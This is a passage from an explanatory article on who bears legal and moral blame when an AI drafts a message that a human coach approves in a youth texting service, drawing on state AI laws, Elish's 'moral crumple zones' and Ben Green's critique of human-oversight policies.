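Of those who may be responsible for a sent message, the responder is the easiest to identify, because she pressed "send". Her employer is usually liable for her negligence at work too, but American law holds companies liable less readily for independent contractors, and Sonar's slides describe its coaches as independent contractors. Even so, a family could claim that Sonar itself was careless in training the coaches, setting their caseloads or supplying the drafts.

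A separate software vendor would point out that a person approved the message. Colorado's Act addresses part of this dispute by imposing no liability on practitioners for defects attributable to an AI's developer or deployer, and it leaves those companies subject to consumer protection law. But the clause applies only within the part of the Act about advertising, and it doesn't excuse practitioners from reviewing what the AI gives them.

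A school might be held responsible for choosing the service badly, giving it an out-of-date emergency contact or ignoring an alert. If the Florida counsellor EdSurge followed had missed her evening alert, her district would have had to explain why a student's safety depended on her checking her phone. But public schools often have partial immunity from lawsuits, and the schools section of Nevada's Act sets no penalty for a school that breaks it.

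Current lawsuits against chatbot makers may do little to settle how to divide blame for a message that an AI drafted and a person approved. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, the Associated Press reported. But ChatGPT writes to its users directly, so even a clear ruling against OpenAI would leave that question open.

### Blaming the nearest human

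In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, argues that the human operator of a highly automated system tends to take the moral and legal blame when something goes wrong, even with little control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

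Dani's coach was in a similar position. Her screen showed an accurate summary, a cheerful draft and no risk flag. If Dani had come to harm, the log would have shown the coach's name next to the message, but the decisions about what the summary should include would have been much harder to trace.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The promise of oversight can also legitimise a flawed tool, because officials feel able to adopt software they would otherwise have rejected. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. For a school, this would mean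 asking for the results of seeded-error tests before signing the contract, rather than relying on an assurance that a person approves every message.

There is still a good case for keeping a named professional responsible. A mother who wants to know why nobody asked her son about his room needs someone who can explain and whom a licensing board can question. If responsibility is spread over a coach, a company, a model's maker and a district, each can blame the others. A clinician who could lose her licence also has a strong reason to refuse to supervise 30 chats per coach, and a better chance than a contractor of being heard.

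Elish's objection is strongest when the named person is the coach, who controls neither the caseload nor the software. It would be fairer to hold one of the licensed clinicians above Sonar's coaches responsible, if that person could cap caseloads, change the flag threshold and switch off the drafts. The coach would still be responsible for what she could see. If she sends "This stays between us" knowing it is false, she is partly at fault. But Dani's coach could have found his October message only by rereading months of texts, and whoever decided that she should work from a summary bears more of the blame than she does.
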